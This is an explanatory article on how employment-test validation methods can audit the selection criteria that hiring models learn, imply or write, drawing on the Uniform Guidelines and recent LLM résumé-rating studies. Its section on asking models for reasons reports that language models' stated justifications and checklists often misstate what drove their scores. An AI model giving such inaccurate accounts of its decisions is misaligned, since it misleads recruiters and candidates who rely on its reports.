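# Using Employment-Test Validation to Audit the Selection Criteria a Model Learns or Generates

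## How do psychologists show that a hiring test is valid?

Employment-test validation means gathering evidence that the scores from a hiring procedure justify the decisions an employer bases on them. It covers anything that sorts candidates, including written exams, interviews, and minimum years of experience in a similar job. Industrial-organizational (I-O) psychologists, who study people at work, ask whether the procedure's content matches the job, whether its scores predict performance once people are hired, and whether the scores measure the intended quality. Some employers now also rank applicants with machine-learning models. These models apply standards even if nobody wrote them down, and validation is an obvious place to look for a way to check them.

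### Two meanings of "criterion"

Psychologists use "criterion" to mean the outcome that a hiring test should predict, such as job performance or staying in the job. In ordinary speech, by contrast, selection criteria are the standards an employer uses to choose people, such as two years of customer service or a typing speed above fifty words a minute.

Suppose a phone company is hiring a call-centre agent to answer billing questions. It may use two years of customer service as a selection criterion, which it knows about each candidate when the application arrives. In hiring research, psychologists use "criterion" for the outcome the employer wants to forecast, such as the share of calls the agent settles without a second call, which can be measured only after the agent has worked for some months. They call the years of experience a predictor, meaning any score or fact about a candidate used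 to forecast the criterion. Machine-learning engineers call predictors features and the criterion the target or label, though the label in a hiring dataset is often something other than job performance.

The plural "criteria" causes most of the confusion. The main US federal text on the subject, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted jointly with three other agencies, uses "criteria" to mean measures of job outcomes. A recruiter would take the word to mean the requirements in a job advert. It is safer to use "the criterion" for the outcome and "selection criteria" for the standards used to choose candidates.

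### From job analysis to inference

A validation study starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of the job's tasks and the knowledge, skills and abilities they require. For the billing line, an analyst might listen to a few hundred calls, interview supervisors, and list the tasks: find the customer's account, work out what the complaint is about, explain a charge, type a record while talking, calm an angry customer. Experienced agents then rate each task for importance and frequency. The Uniform Guidelines allow any method of job analysis that yields the information needed for the chosen kind of evidence. They also accept a lighter review for some outcomes whose importance an employer can show directly, including error rate, absenteeism and length of service.

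Psychologists then use the analysis to choose a predictor. If typing while listening takes up a third of every call, a test of typing from speech is a better choice than a test of copying from a printed page.

The next step is to choose the criterion, and outsiders tend to underrate its importance. Average call length is easy to use because the phone system already logs it, but an agent can shorten calls by getting rid of customers. The share of calls resolved on the first attempt is closer to what the company wants, but it puts agents who work the shift with the hardest cases at a disadvantage. Supervisors' ratings cover more of the job but also reflect the supervisors' likes and dislikes. The Uniform Guidelines therefore call for checking every criterion measure for bias. They also call for safeguards that keep test scores from influencing judgments of employees, because a supervisor who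 knows that an agent scored 92 on the entry test may rate the agent with that number in mind, and the study will then partly correlate the test with itself.

The analyst then collects predictor and criterion scores for the same people and judges whether they support a particular use of the test. The Uniform Guidelines explicitly warn that evidence strong enough to support a pass/fail screen may be too weak to support ranking applicants from top to bottom. A simulated call, for example, might separate hopeless candidates from adequate ones but not adequate candidates from excellent ones. An employer who ranked applicants by their scores on it would then be ordering most of the list by noise. The warning is especially relevant to models because many of them produce rankings.

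### Content, criterion-related and construct evidence

The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds of validity evidence. Their legal force is in dispute. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the validation rules unlawful in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. Psychologists still commonly use the definitions, and a single job can illustrate all three.

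**Content evidence** is data showing that what the procedure examines "is representative of important aspects of performance on the job". For the billing line, the employer could have an actor call about a disputed charge while the candidate works in a copy of the account system. Assessors score whether the candidate finds the charge, explains it correctly and leaves a usable record. The evidence is stronger the more closely the exercise matches the real work in manner, setting and difficulty. The employer does not need to show that scores correlate with later performance.

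The drafters limited the use of content evidence. It cannot by itself support a procedure meant to measure traits such as intelligence, personality, common sense or leadership, because nobody can observe a trait and compare it with a sample of work. It also cannot support testing for anything that new employees will learn on the job. If the company teaches its price plans in the first two weeks, the simulated call should not require applicants to know them.

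**Criterion-related evidence** consists of data showing that scores are "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of job performance". The employer gives the simulated call to 200 new agents and later correlates their scores with the share of calls each one settles between the fourth and ninth months. The test doesn't have to resemble the job, so in principle even a horoscope could supply this evidence if the correlation held up.

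**Construct evidence** shows that a procedure measures how far candidates possess some identifiable characteristic, and that the characteristic matters for success in the job. A construct is the concept or characteristic a test is designed to measure, such as conscientiousness. Suppose the job analysis points to composure, meaning the capacity to stay patient with people who shout, and the employer buys a questionnaire with "composure" in its title. The employer needs evidence that the questionnaire measures composure. Scores should agree with other measures of composure, such as former colleagues' ratings (convergent evidence), and much less with measures of different things, such as vocabulary (discriminant evidence). The employer also needs evidence that composure matters for handling calls, and for this the Uniform Guidelines call for at least one criterion-related study, done in this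 job or a comparable one elsewhere. The agencies described this work as "extensive and arduous". They also refused to accept a procedure's name or descriptive label, promotional literature, or sellers' testimonials as evidence of validity.

### From three types to one concept

Under the 1978 scheme an employer may rely on any one of the three kinds of evidence, but one kind can look good even when the scores do not measure what the employer thinks they measure. The simulated call closely resembles the job, so its content evidence is good, yet the assessors may be giving higher marks to candidates whose accents they like. The questionnaire may correlate with supervisors' ratings only because both favour talkative people.

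Samuel Messick made this objection more generally in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), calling the division into three separate and substitutable types "fragmented and incomplete". He held that validity is a property of what the scores mean and of the actions people base on that meaning, not of the test itself, since the same test can yield scores with different meanings when different people use it. Content and correlations then both provide evidence about what the scores mean. Messick still distinguished six aspects of validity: content, substantive, structural, generalizability, external and consequential. The substantive aspect, for instance, concerns why people answer as they do. He also thought that no single form of evidence is indispensable. An employer that hires too few people for a criterion-related study, or has no trustworthy outcome data, must rely more on other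 evidence and still needs to make a compelling argument for validity.

The profession largely adopted this view. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), state in their opening chapter, *Validity*, that "Validity is a unitary concept." They call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so a new use needs its own support. Instead of types of validity, the *Standards* list sources of evidence: test content, the processes by which people respond, the internal structure of the test, relations between scores and other variables, and the consequences of testing. Criterion-related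 evidence falls under relations to other variables, as do convergent and discriminant evidence.

In practice the unitary view turns a validation study into an argument with several premises. The chapter's own illustration is a mathematics test for entry to an advanced course. Translated to the simulated call, the premises would run roughly like this:

1. Accurate look-up and calm explanation matter in the billing job.
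2. The simulation contains those tasks in sensible proportion.
3. A candidate would score about the same with another scripted caller or another assessor.
4. Irrelevant things, such as accent or familiarity with one brand of software, do not move the scores much.
5. The share of calls settled first time is a fair measure of an agent's success.
6. High scorers settle more calls than low scorers.

A strong correlation establishes the sixth premise but not the others. *Validity* states that a strong predictor-criterion relationship is not ordinarily enough to justify using an employment test. The fourth premise fails when something outside the intended quality affects the scores, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. The opposite fault, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the quality. For example, a simulated call with only polite callers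 would underrepresent composure.

People still disagree about the place of consequences in the unitary view. Messick counted the social consequences of using a test as part of validity. Under the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a difference in hiring rates between groups counts against validity only if it can be traced to a fault in the scores, as when an employer uses a sophisticated reading test for a job that needs minimal literacy. Otherwise, the difference is a matter for deciding whether to use the test. These positions are closer than they sound, because Messick also separated harms caused by invalid measurement from harms that follow valid measurement, and left the latter to social policy.

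The current professional standard for hiring is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). A committee spent three years bringing this fifth edition into line with the 2014 *Standards*, and the APA's governing council approved it as an official APA statement in August 2018. Psychologists practising in the United States therefore work with a 1978 federal text that lists three kinds of study and a 2018 professional text that follows the unitary view. Referring to three kinds of *evidence*, rather than three kinds of validity, is compatible with both.

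### Reliability

Before scores can mean anything they have to hold still. The California State Personnel Board, summarising the testing standards for its own examiners, defines reliability as the consistency of measurements on repetition of the testing procedure. If a candidate takes the simulated call on Monday and again on Thursday, or if two assessors score the same recording, the results should be close. Psychologists express this as a coefficient between 0 and 1. A reliable test can still be useless (shoe size is very reliable), but an unreliable one cannot predict much, and the classical formula gives the ceiling:

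observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of predictor × reliability of criterion)

The second reliability in that formula is often the lower one. The reference list of the SIOP Principles includes a 2014 chapter by Dan Putka and Brian Hoffman titled "The reliability of job performance ratings equals 0.52", and a 2000 article by Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon that disputes that agreement between raters estimates this reliability at all. If 0.52 is about right, even a perfect test could not correlate with one supervisor's ratings above √0.52, or about 0.72. Suppose composure truly correlates 0.5 with performance, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. The employer will see a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.52), or about 0.32. A modest correlation in a validation report can therefore come from a poor test or from a poor record of who did well, and the employer can't tell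 which from the correlation alone.

### The validity coefficient, and two ways to get one

The validity coefficient is the correlation between predictor scores *x* and the criterion *y* across the people in the study:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. An r of 0 means the score does not help a straight-line forecast of performance, and an r of 1 means the forecast is perfect. The square of r is the share of the variation in the criterion that the scores account for, so scores with an r of 0.2 account for 4 percent and scores with an r of 0.4 account for 16 percent.

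The Uniform Guidelines generally treat a procedure as related to the criterion when the correlation (r) is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large no more than one time in twenty. They set no minimum size for r, and significance depends heavily on the number of people. An r of 0.2 reaches the 0.05 level with about 100 people, and an r of 0.05, which is close to worthless for most purposes, reaches it with about 1,540. The agencies that issued the Guidelines reserved close review for procedures that combine a large sample, a low coefficient and a large adverse impact (markedly lower selection rates for some group). An online hiring system handles so many applicants that almost any correlation will be significant, so an auditor should look at the size of r first.

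Psychologists collect the data using one of two standard designs. In a **predictive** study, the employer tests applicants, hires some of them, and collects the criterion data later. This matches the real hiring situation, but it is slow. Ideally the employer also ignores the scores when hiring, so that the study can measure how low scorers perform on the job. Few employers are willing to do this, and the Uniform Guidelines do not require anyone to hire people for the sake of a study. In a **concurrent** study, the employer tests its current agents and compares their scores with performance data from about the same time. This takes weeks, while a predictive study takes a year.

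A concurrent study tests current agents, who differ from applicants. They have already passed some earlier selection, the worst have probably left, and those who remain have learned things on the job. A quiz on billing disputes might correlate with performance among current staff because good agents pick up the answers at work, but predict nothing among newcomers. The Uniform Guidelines therefore ask users of concurrent studies to consider how far the test covers what employees learn after they start. *Validity* notes that predictive studies preserve the time gap between test and outcome that exists in practice, and suggests looking at earlier research in the same domain to see whether the two designs usually agree.

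### What a coefficient means for the people hired

Correlations are hard to grasp intuitively, so an expectancy table converts them into the proportion of hires who succeed. The conversion also requires the selection rate, which is the proportion of applicants the employer hires, and the base rate, which is the proportion of applicants who would succeed if the employer hired everybody. The table below assumes that the base rate is 50 percent, that the employer hires the highest scorers first, and that scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution.

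| Validity coefficient | Successful hires, hiring 1 applicant in 2 | Successful hires, hiring 1 applicant in 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| r = 0.2 | 56% | 60% |
| r = 0.4 | 63% | 71% |

(The middle column is easy to check, because with both rates at one half the share is exactly ½ + arcsin(r)/π.)

Say 160 people apply to the billing line, about 80 of them would do the job well, and the company hires 40. With a worthless test, about 20 of the 40 work out. At r = 0.2 it is about 24, and at r = 0.4 about 28. Four more good hires in every 40 are worth a significant amount of money to a company that hires thousands of agents a year, so even a coefficient of 0.2 is useful. But at r = 0.4 the company still turns away about 52 people who would have done the job well, or about 43 percent of the 120 it rejects. A score can therefore be useful to an employer on average and still be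 a weak predictor of how any one person will do.

The base rate, the share of applicants who would succeed if hired, matters as much. If it is 80 percent, hiring the top quarter on a test with r = 0.2 raises the share of good hires only to 87 percent. A seller of a test with no validity could truthfully report that four out of five of its recommended candidates did well. Success rates among hires should therefore be compared with the base rate before they count as evidence, but the base rate is often unknown because employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

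### Criteria that nobody wrote

These methods were developed for tests that people wrote deliberately. Someone analysed the billing job, decided that composure mattered, and wrote questions to measure it. An auditor who doubts question 14 can ask its author what it is meant to measure.

A model's selection criteria have no such history. A model that learns from past hiring records ends up with features and weights that nobody chose one by one. A language model that ranks résumés applies standards that nobody has listed. If an employer asks the same language model to write a scoring rubric, the items are at least readable, but they may not be based on a job analysis. In a statement on artificial intelligence, SIOP (2024) takes the position that its Principles apply to all selection procedures, including those that use machine learning, game-based assessment, or the analysis of voices and faces.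 That position establishes which standard applies but leaves open how to meet it. NCME's *Testing Standards* page lists a related difficulty among the main technology issues of the 2014 revision, the tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate what they are using.

Criterion-related evidence seems the easiest to apply to a model, because an auditor can compute a correlation for any score, whatever produced it. Content and construct evidence both depend on knowing what the procedure examines, and with a model, the auditor has to find that out first. The auditor therefore reverses the usual order, starting with the scores, then identifying the standards behind them, and then relating those standards to the job. It is unclear whether methods designed to check deliberate choices can also check standards that nobody deliberately chose.

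## What selection criteria does a model learn or generate, and how can they be found out?

Suppose the phone company replaces its simulated call with a model that ranks applicants for the billing line. The company could build the ranking in three different ways, and an auditor would have to look for the selection criteria in a different place for each.

- **Fitted criteria.** The company trains a model on its records of past agents. The fitting procedure gives each feature a weight according to how well it separated, say, agents who stayed a year from agents who left.
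- **Implicit criteria.** The company gives résumés to a general-purpose language model and asks for a rating from 0 to 10. Nobody supplies a list of standards, but the ratings still trade experience against typing speed in some regular way.
- **Written criteria.** The company asks a language model to turn the job advert into a rubric, and a person or a model then scores applicants with it.

An auditor can read fitted weights directly but has to infer implicit criteria from the ratings. Written criteria are also readable, but a model that scores with a rubric may apply a different standard from the one written. One product may combine all three, with one model writing the rubric, another applying it, and a fitted model turning the item scores into a ranking.

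### Keys that score whatever predicted success

Psychologists used selection criteria fitted to data long before machine learning. In the 1920s, life insurers began choosing salesmen with questionnaires about an applicant's past, known as biodata (short for biographical data). According to van Rijn's *Biodata* (1992), the right answer to each question is whichever one successful employees gave more often than unsuccessful ones, so it isn't known in advance. Psychologists call this empirical keying.

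In one common method, the analyst sorts people by the outcome, then compares how often the top third and the bottom third chose each answer to each question. An answer earns a point if the top group chose it more often by at least five percentage points, loses a point if the bottom group did, and otherwise scores zero. If 40 percent of the top third of billing agents and 30 percent of the bottom third had grown up with younger siblings, that answer would earn a point, whether or not anyone could explain why it was linked to the outcome.

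A fitted hiring model works like an empirical key, but with more features and finer weights, and Campion and Campion list scoring biodata items among the published uses of machine learning in selection. The old objections to empirical keys are therefore relevant to hiring models.

Critics called building scoring keys without theory "dustbowl empiricism" because it predicted success without explaining it. In *Item Selection Counts* (2000), Reiter-Palmon and Connelly built keys from a 389-item questionnaire that 1,969 university entrants had filled in. They could not explain many of the items in one key for high-school grades that was built without theory. Theory also improved prediction. With one keying method, the correlation with college grades four years later was 0.32 higher in new students when the key started from items psychologists had picked for a reason, rather than from the same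 number of random items.

Keys also pick up chance patterns in the sample. Mael and Hirsch (1993), in *Rainforest Empiricism and Quasi-Rationality*, give the example of a question about years of varsity chess. Suppose the average performance rating is 2.8 for people who never played, 3.1 for one year, 3.4 for two, 3.0 for three and 3.7 for four. A strict key would score three years of chess below one year. There is no obvious reason for that dip, and it would probably vanish in the next sample. Such patterns are one cause of shrinkage, the drop in a key's correlation with performance when it is applied to new people.

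The objection most relevant to hiring law concerns items that stand in for group membership, such as place of residence, owning or renting a home, and parents' education. Van Rijn recounts the debate. Pace and Schoenfeldt argued in 1977 that a scoring key based only on correlations might be legal but still violate the spirit of civil rights law, and they wanted to exclude any item without a rational link to the job. Crosby and Mitchell replied in 1988 that this was too strict, since the Uniform Guidelines accept criterion-related evidence on its own.

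Biodata answers earn points for predicting the chosen criterion, so a key fitted to supervisors' ratings will reward whatever the supervisors rewarded, including their biases. Van Rijn therefore claims too much when he writes that biodata is "job-related by definition" because only answers that predict success earn points. Similarly, the weights of a model trained on past hiring decisions describe the recruiters' choices and don't directly measure who did the job well.

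Requiring items to be explainable may reduce predictive accuracy only slightly. In a study for the US Office of Personnel Management that van Rijn reports, psychologists dropped 20 of a questionnaire's 64 items to reduce group differences. Its correlation with performance fell from 0.33 to 0.32, while the gap between black and white applicants narrowed from 0.34 to 0.26 standard deviations and the gap between men and women from 0.26 to 0.15. This is only one questionnaire, but it is evidence against assuming that every odd feature in a model improves its predictions.

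### Learning something from a fitted key

Mael and Hirsch proposed "rainforest empiricism", which keeps the data-driven weights but lets judgment overrule them where they make no sense, as with the chess players. They tried it on 2,565 cadets from two successive classes at the US Military Academy, using 73 mostly verifiable questions about the cadets' past. They fitted a separate scoring key to each of four leadership ratings, from basic training, the autumn term, the spring term and summer field training.

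In the first class, the keys for basic and field training correlated at 0.72 with each other, and the keys for the two academic terms at 0.79. Correlations between the field keys and the term keys were about 0.3 or lower. The field keys rewarded athletic and rugged pastimes, while the term keys rewarded school offices, academic achievement and time spent on homework. Superiors rated the same twelve dimensions of leadership throughout, yet a different sort of person scored well in training than in the academic terms. A single key would not have shown this. An auditor could run the same check on a modern hiring model with little effort, by fitting the same features to several outcomes and comparing the weights.

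A model's selection criteria are harder to find when the model is not a simple sum. A random forest, for instance, averages the predictions of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each of which combines features differently. Gonzalez, Capman and colleagues (2019), in *Where's the I-O?*, discuss tools that help, such as LIME, which estimates which features mattered most in a particular region of a model's predictions. They note that these tools may show which features drive a prediction but not why. They want a job analysis to guide the choice and interpretation of features, and they say patterns in past employment data should not automatically guide future decisions.

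### Recovering criteria from ratings

A language model that rates résumés has no scoring key for an auditor to inspect. Its billions of parameters serve every task it performs, and none is labelled "customer service". The auditor can instead use policy capturing, a method psychologists have long used to study human judges. The auditor varies the candidates' attributes independently, collects the model's ratings, and regresses the ratings on the attributes. The regression coefficients show how much weight the model gives each attribute.

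Take two attributes for the billing line, two years of customer service and fast typing, and write four résumés that are otherwise identical. Suppose the model gives 4 to the candidate with neither, 5 to the one who only types fast, 7 to the one who only has the experience, and 8 to the one with both. Then

score = 4 + 3 × (experience) + 1 × (typing)

and experience counts three times as much as typing. Now suppose the ratings are 4, 4, 4 and 8, so that the model gives credit only for the combination. The regression will still return a weight of 2 for each attribute, but it will fit badly, with an R² (the share of the variation in ratings that the weighted sum reproduces) of 0.67. The weights are only as good a description as that fit.

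The attributes have to vary independently because they are correlated in real applications. Experienced agents tend to be older and to ask for more pay, so ratings of real résumés cannot show whether the model responded to experience, age or pay. Economists solve the same problem with human recruiters by sending out fictitious résumés. A language model can rate every combination of attributes, which would be slow and expensive with people.

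Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this for the freelance marketplace Malt, where they work. They wrote 10,800 synthetic profiles of full-stack web developers, varying skills, experience, daily rate, working arrangements, reputation on the platform, previous employers, education and first name. They paired each profile with each of 16 project briefs, making 172,800 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model the platform already used, rated the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale and gave a short justification. The team ran each pair three times and averaged the scores. Scores differed between runs for only 2.48 percent of pairs.

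A weighted sum of the attributes fitted the scores with an R² of 0.90. A random forest, which can also capture interactions between attributes, reached 0.93, so in this setting the model behaved much like a points system. The table gives the weights as changes from a reference candidate, a man with a European name, a master's degree, a strong reputation and a perfect match to the brief.

| Departure from the reference candidate | Change in score |
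| --- | --- |
| One year of experience where the brief asks for five | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| More distant skill (Angular instead of Node.js) | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Wants remote work where the brief requires presence | −0.5 |
| Closely related skill (NestJS instead of Node.js) | −0.3 |
| More experience than required | +0.07 |
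| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Woman's European name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

Under these weights, a junior developer who is new to the platform loses 3.45 points, while a developer with the more distant skill, a poorly matched rate and an unwelcome preference for remote work loses at most 1.8. A client might endorse or object to this ordering, but nobody could have known before the experiment that the model used it.

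The penalty for a *low* daily rate is the oddest entry, since clients presumably prefer to pay less. One of the model's justifications was that a rate below the offer "may indicate limited experience", but the profile already states the candidate's years of experience. If that explanation were right, the penalty should be smaller for developers whose profile lists nine years, which a further regression on the same data could check.

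### Different weights for different groups

A name with no effect on average can still change how other attributes count. To look for this, Hoffmann and colleagues added interaction terms, which let each weight differ by group:

score = α + θ × group + Σ βₖxₖ + Σ φₖ(xₖ × group)

Here θ is the group's difference in score when everything else matches the brief, and each φ is the extra penalty or leniency that the group receives on attribute *k*. Candidates with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than European men when everything else matched the brief. They lost 0.071 fewer points than European men for too little experience, but 0.068 more for having no platform history. An Arabic-named developer whose only weakness is having no platform history therefore scores about 0.09 points below an otherwise identical European-named man, and one whose only weakness is inexperience scores about 0.05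 above. Women had no penalty when everything else matched the brief. They lost more than men for undercharging and for experience in another industry, and less for inexperience or a bachelor's degree.

The paper describes these patterns as fundamentally different evaluation criteria for different groups, which seems too strong. The largest difference for Arabic names is about 3 percent of the main experience penalty, and the overall standard deviation of the scores is 1.3. Statistical significance means little in a sample of 172,800 pairs.

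The paper's two side experiments give more reason for concern. When the team asked the model to rank three candidates, skills became by far the heaviest factor, experience and reputation lost weight, and names and education gained it. That makes sense, since small differences matter most between nearly equal candidates, who are common in hiring. When the team repeated the scoring for writers of search-engine content, women's names did lower the average score, and Arabic names raised it slightly. So the absence of an average name effect holds for one occupation, one prompt and one model, and an auditor could not assume it for another job.

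### What the recovered weights leave out

A regression can only estimate weights for attributes that the experimenter varied. The Malt profiles did not vary career gaps, writing style, hobbies or spelling mistakes, so we cannot tell from the study whether any of these would affect a score. The R² of 0.90 means that the varied attributes explain 90 percent of the variation in scores across these profiles. The share could be much lower for real résumés, which vary in more ways.

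The size of a weight also depends on the values the experimenter chose. Skills look less important than experience in the table partly because even the "distant" developer knew JavaScript. If some profiles had belonged to accountants, skills would surely have had the largest weight. In the replication with content writers, skill matching had a much larger weight, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the skills they picked.

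In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six ways of asking a model to judge résumés: a shortlist-or-reject decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. For each of 14 job adverts from India, in fields from software to medicine, they produced a baseline résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, in every combination, which gave 15 résumés per job and 210 in all. Four open-weight language models judged each résumé 20 times.

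The 0–100 score responded most to changes in qualifications. For a backend software job, the mean score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. The same model shortlisted every version every time, so an auditor who saw only the shortlist decisions would have concluded that none of these qualifications mattered. Roy and colleagues also ran regressions much like those in the Malt study. The required qualifications carried detectably different weights in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model when the regressions used the 0–100 scores, but in only 15 when they used shortlist decisions.

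Scores also mean different things from one model to the next. The cutoff that best reproduced a model's own shortlist decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so MiniMax-M3 would usually shortlist a candidate it scored 60, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would usually reject one.

The order of the résumés affected the models' choices, which no hiring standard could justify. Given two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best in last place. Anyone estimating a model's selection policy from comparisons therefore has to present every order and average the results, or the weights will partly reflect position. Order will still affect a deployed system that shows each pair only once, so the averaged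 weights won't fully describe its choices.

### Why not just ask the model for its reasons?

Asking a model for its criteria would take much less work than rating 172,800 pairs, but Roy and colleagues found that the models' stated justifications often diverge from their decisions. Language models readily supply justifications, which usually sound like something a recruiter might write.

The checklist format suggests how that can happen. All four models reliably detected an added preferred qualification. When a required one was removed, the share of checklists that reflected the loss ranged from 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26 percent for MiniMax-M3, whose backend scores had dropped by 12.5 points. So a model's score can drop when a skill is missing even though its checklist is likely to list that skill as present. A recruiter who read only the checklist would be misinformed about the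 candidate, and perhaps about the reason for the score.

Roy and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions, assessments and reasons agree with each other and with the résumé. They do not claim to show what goes on inside the model. Agreement would not prove that a reason caused the decision, but disagreement is enough to rule out using the reasons as a record of the criteria. The reasons are better treated as guesses to test. For example, the low-rate explanation in the Malt study can be tested by looking at experienced developers separately.

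### Criteria that a model writes down

Roy and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 to list the qualifications for each job. The model put each advert into a standard format and sorted its contents into required and preferred qualifications, so the list can hardly be better than the advert. For the backend job, it listed backend experience, REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data), SQL and automated testing as required, and Docker among the preferred qualifications. Fifteen experts then reviewed whether the résumés built from these lists suited the jobs.

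People can also write the rubric and leave only the scoring to the model. For *AutoScreen-FW*, Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) compiled a rubric from Japanese career guides for new graduates. It covers content, structure and language, including whether an answer opens with its conclusion. But their prompt also includes sample résumés with ratings, chosen so that the model will pick up a particular judge's taste, and a description of the expert the model should play. That description lists "excessive humility" as a common fault, but the rubric does not mention it. A candidate or auditor who read only the rubric would not know about this criterion.

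Developers can also revise a written rubric to suit the model. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes screening applications to an undergraduate research programme on Passion, Clarity of Purpose and Resilience, each split into two parts scored from 0 to 3. The team revised the rubric after reviewing the model's output and found that the model scored much better when observable behaviour, rather than a general impression, distinguished the levels. For example, one descriptor is based on whether the applicant "mentions both their interest in STEM and their motivation to continue in STEM".

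This was an improvement because the programme's coordinator could now check each score against the passage cited for it. But it also means that an applicant can now satisfy the descriptor by mentioning two things in a personal statement, although the heading still names a quality such as passion.

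## Do the model's criteria match what the job requires?

Once an auditor has a list of a model's selection criteria, people who know the job can compare that list with the work. This method, called content validation, requires a job analysis but no performance data, so it may provide the only evidence an employer can collect for a billing line that opened last month.

### From tasks to a rated list

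The first step is a job analysis. For content evidence, the Uniform Guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), call for it to cover the important work behaviours and their relative importance. When a behaviour can't be observed, such as working out what a complaint is really about, the analyst describes what can be observed, including the product of the work. On the billing line, that product is the written record of the call.

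The employer then recruits a panel of experts, usually experienced agents and their supervisors. Each expert marks every element of the test or rubric as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed this procedure in 1975, along with a number to summarise the votes, the content validity ratio:

ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here *N* is the size of the panel and *n* is the number of experts who chose "essential". The ratio is −1 if nobody did, 0 if half did and +1 if everyone did. If 8 of 10 experts call an element essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.60.

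Eight "essential" votes from a panel of ten give a ratio of 0.60, which is below the minimum for a panel that size. Lawshe published a minimum ratio for each panel size, based on how often a panel would reach that ratio if every expert tossed a coin. Ayre and Scally (2014) recalculated the minimums from exact probabilities in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*. Ten coin-tossers would produce eight or more "essential" votes about 5.5 percent of the time, just over the usual 5 percent limit, so a panel of ten needs nine votes, a ratio of 0.80. A ratio of 0.60 also falls short of Lawshe's original minimum for ten experts, which was 0.62.

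The same ratio of 0.60 passes with 15 experts, because 12 votes out of 15 would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. A panel of five has to be unanimous, while a panel of 40 needs only 26 votes, so an element can pass even if 14 experts disagree. Meeting the minimum shows little more than that the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. The dissenters' reasons are often more useful than the ratio, and *Calculating CVR* (Genareo, 2023), a guide for people running such panels, recommends collecting written comments or interviewing the experts afterwards.

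Finally, the analyst links the list to the job. Every remaining element should match at least one important task, and every important task should match at least one element. The experts rate only what is on the list, so their votes can't reveal a missing element.

### A generated rubric in front of the panel

Suppose the phone company asks a language model for a short rubric for the billing line, then has ten experts vote on it. The votes below are invented to illustrate the method.

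| Item in the generated rubric | "Essential" votes out of 10 | Ratio | Related task in the job analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can explain a disputed charge in plain words | 10 | 1.00 | Explain a charge |
| Shows good judgment | 10 | 1.00 | No single task |
| Types accurately while listening | 9 | 0.80 | Type a record while talking |
| Knows the company's price plans | 9 | 0.80 | Explain a charge |
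| Two years in a call centre | 8 | 0.60 | Depends on the calls |
| Bachelor's degree | 1 | −0.80 | None |

Four of the six items pass on the ratio, but content evidence supports only two of them, the explanation and the typing. The experts were right that an agent must know the price plans, but the company teaches them in the first two weeks, so the rubric shouldn't require applicants to know them. The panel would have caught this if it had been asked whether each item was essential on the first day.

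The item about call-centre experience fails by one vote and might pass with more experts. A better test, suggested by the Uniform Guidelines, is how closely the specific behaviours in the required experience resemble those in the job. Somebody who sold insurance by phone for two years satisfies the item but may never have explained a bill, while somebody who spent a year explaining fees at a bank counter fails it. "Has explained charges or fees to customers" would be a better item than a number of years.

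The rubric also has no item that deals directly with three of the five tasks in the job analysis: finding the customer's account, working out the complaint and calming an angry customer. If the advert didn't mention angry customers, a model working from it was unlikely to include an item on calming them.

### Why a unanimous vote can't support a trait

All ten experts called good judgment essential, and they were probably right. But under the Uniform Guidelines, content evidence alone can't justify selecting people on traits such as judgment, intelligence and aptitude.

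The experts' vote establishes that the job needs judgment, but it is no evidence that a score for judgment based on a résumé reflects how much judgment the candidate has. A typing test hardly has this problem, because the candidate actually types. A score for judgment or intelligence depends on a theory about what is going on in someone's head, and experts on billing calls have no special knowledge of whether that theory is right. The score therefore needs construct or criterion-related evidence to support it.

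Sometimes an employer can avoid the problem by replacing the trait with behaviour. The Guidelines allow content evidence for a skill or ability if the employer defines that skill or ability through observable aspects of the work and shows that the job depends on it. For example, an assessor can watch a simulated call to see whether the candidate refers a suspected fraud to the fraud team instead of promising a refund.

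This limit is especially relevant to language models because they will readily score a candidate on anything a rubric names. The research programme described in the previous section scored applicants on passion and resilience, and its developers improved the rubric by tying scores to things applicants mention. Those mentions can be observed in a personal statement, but they aren't samples of research work, so the rubric would still need another kind of evidence.

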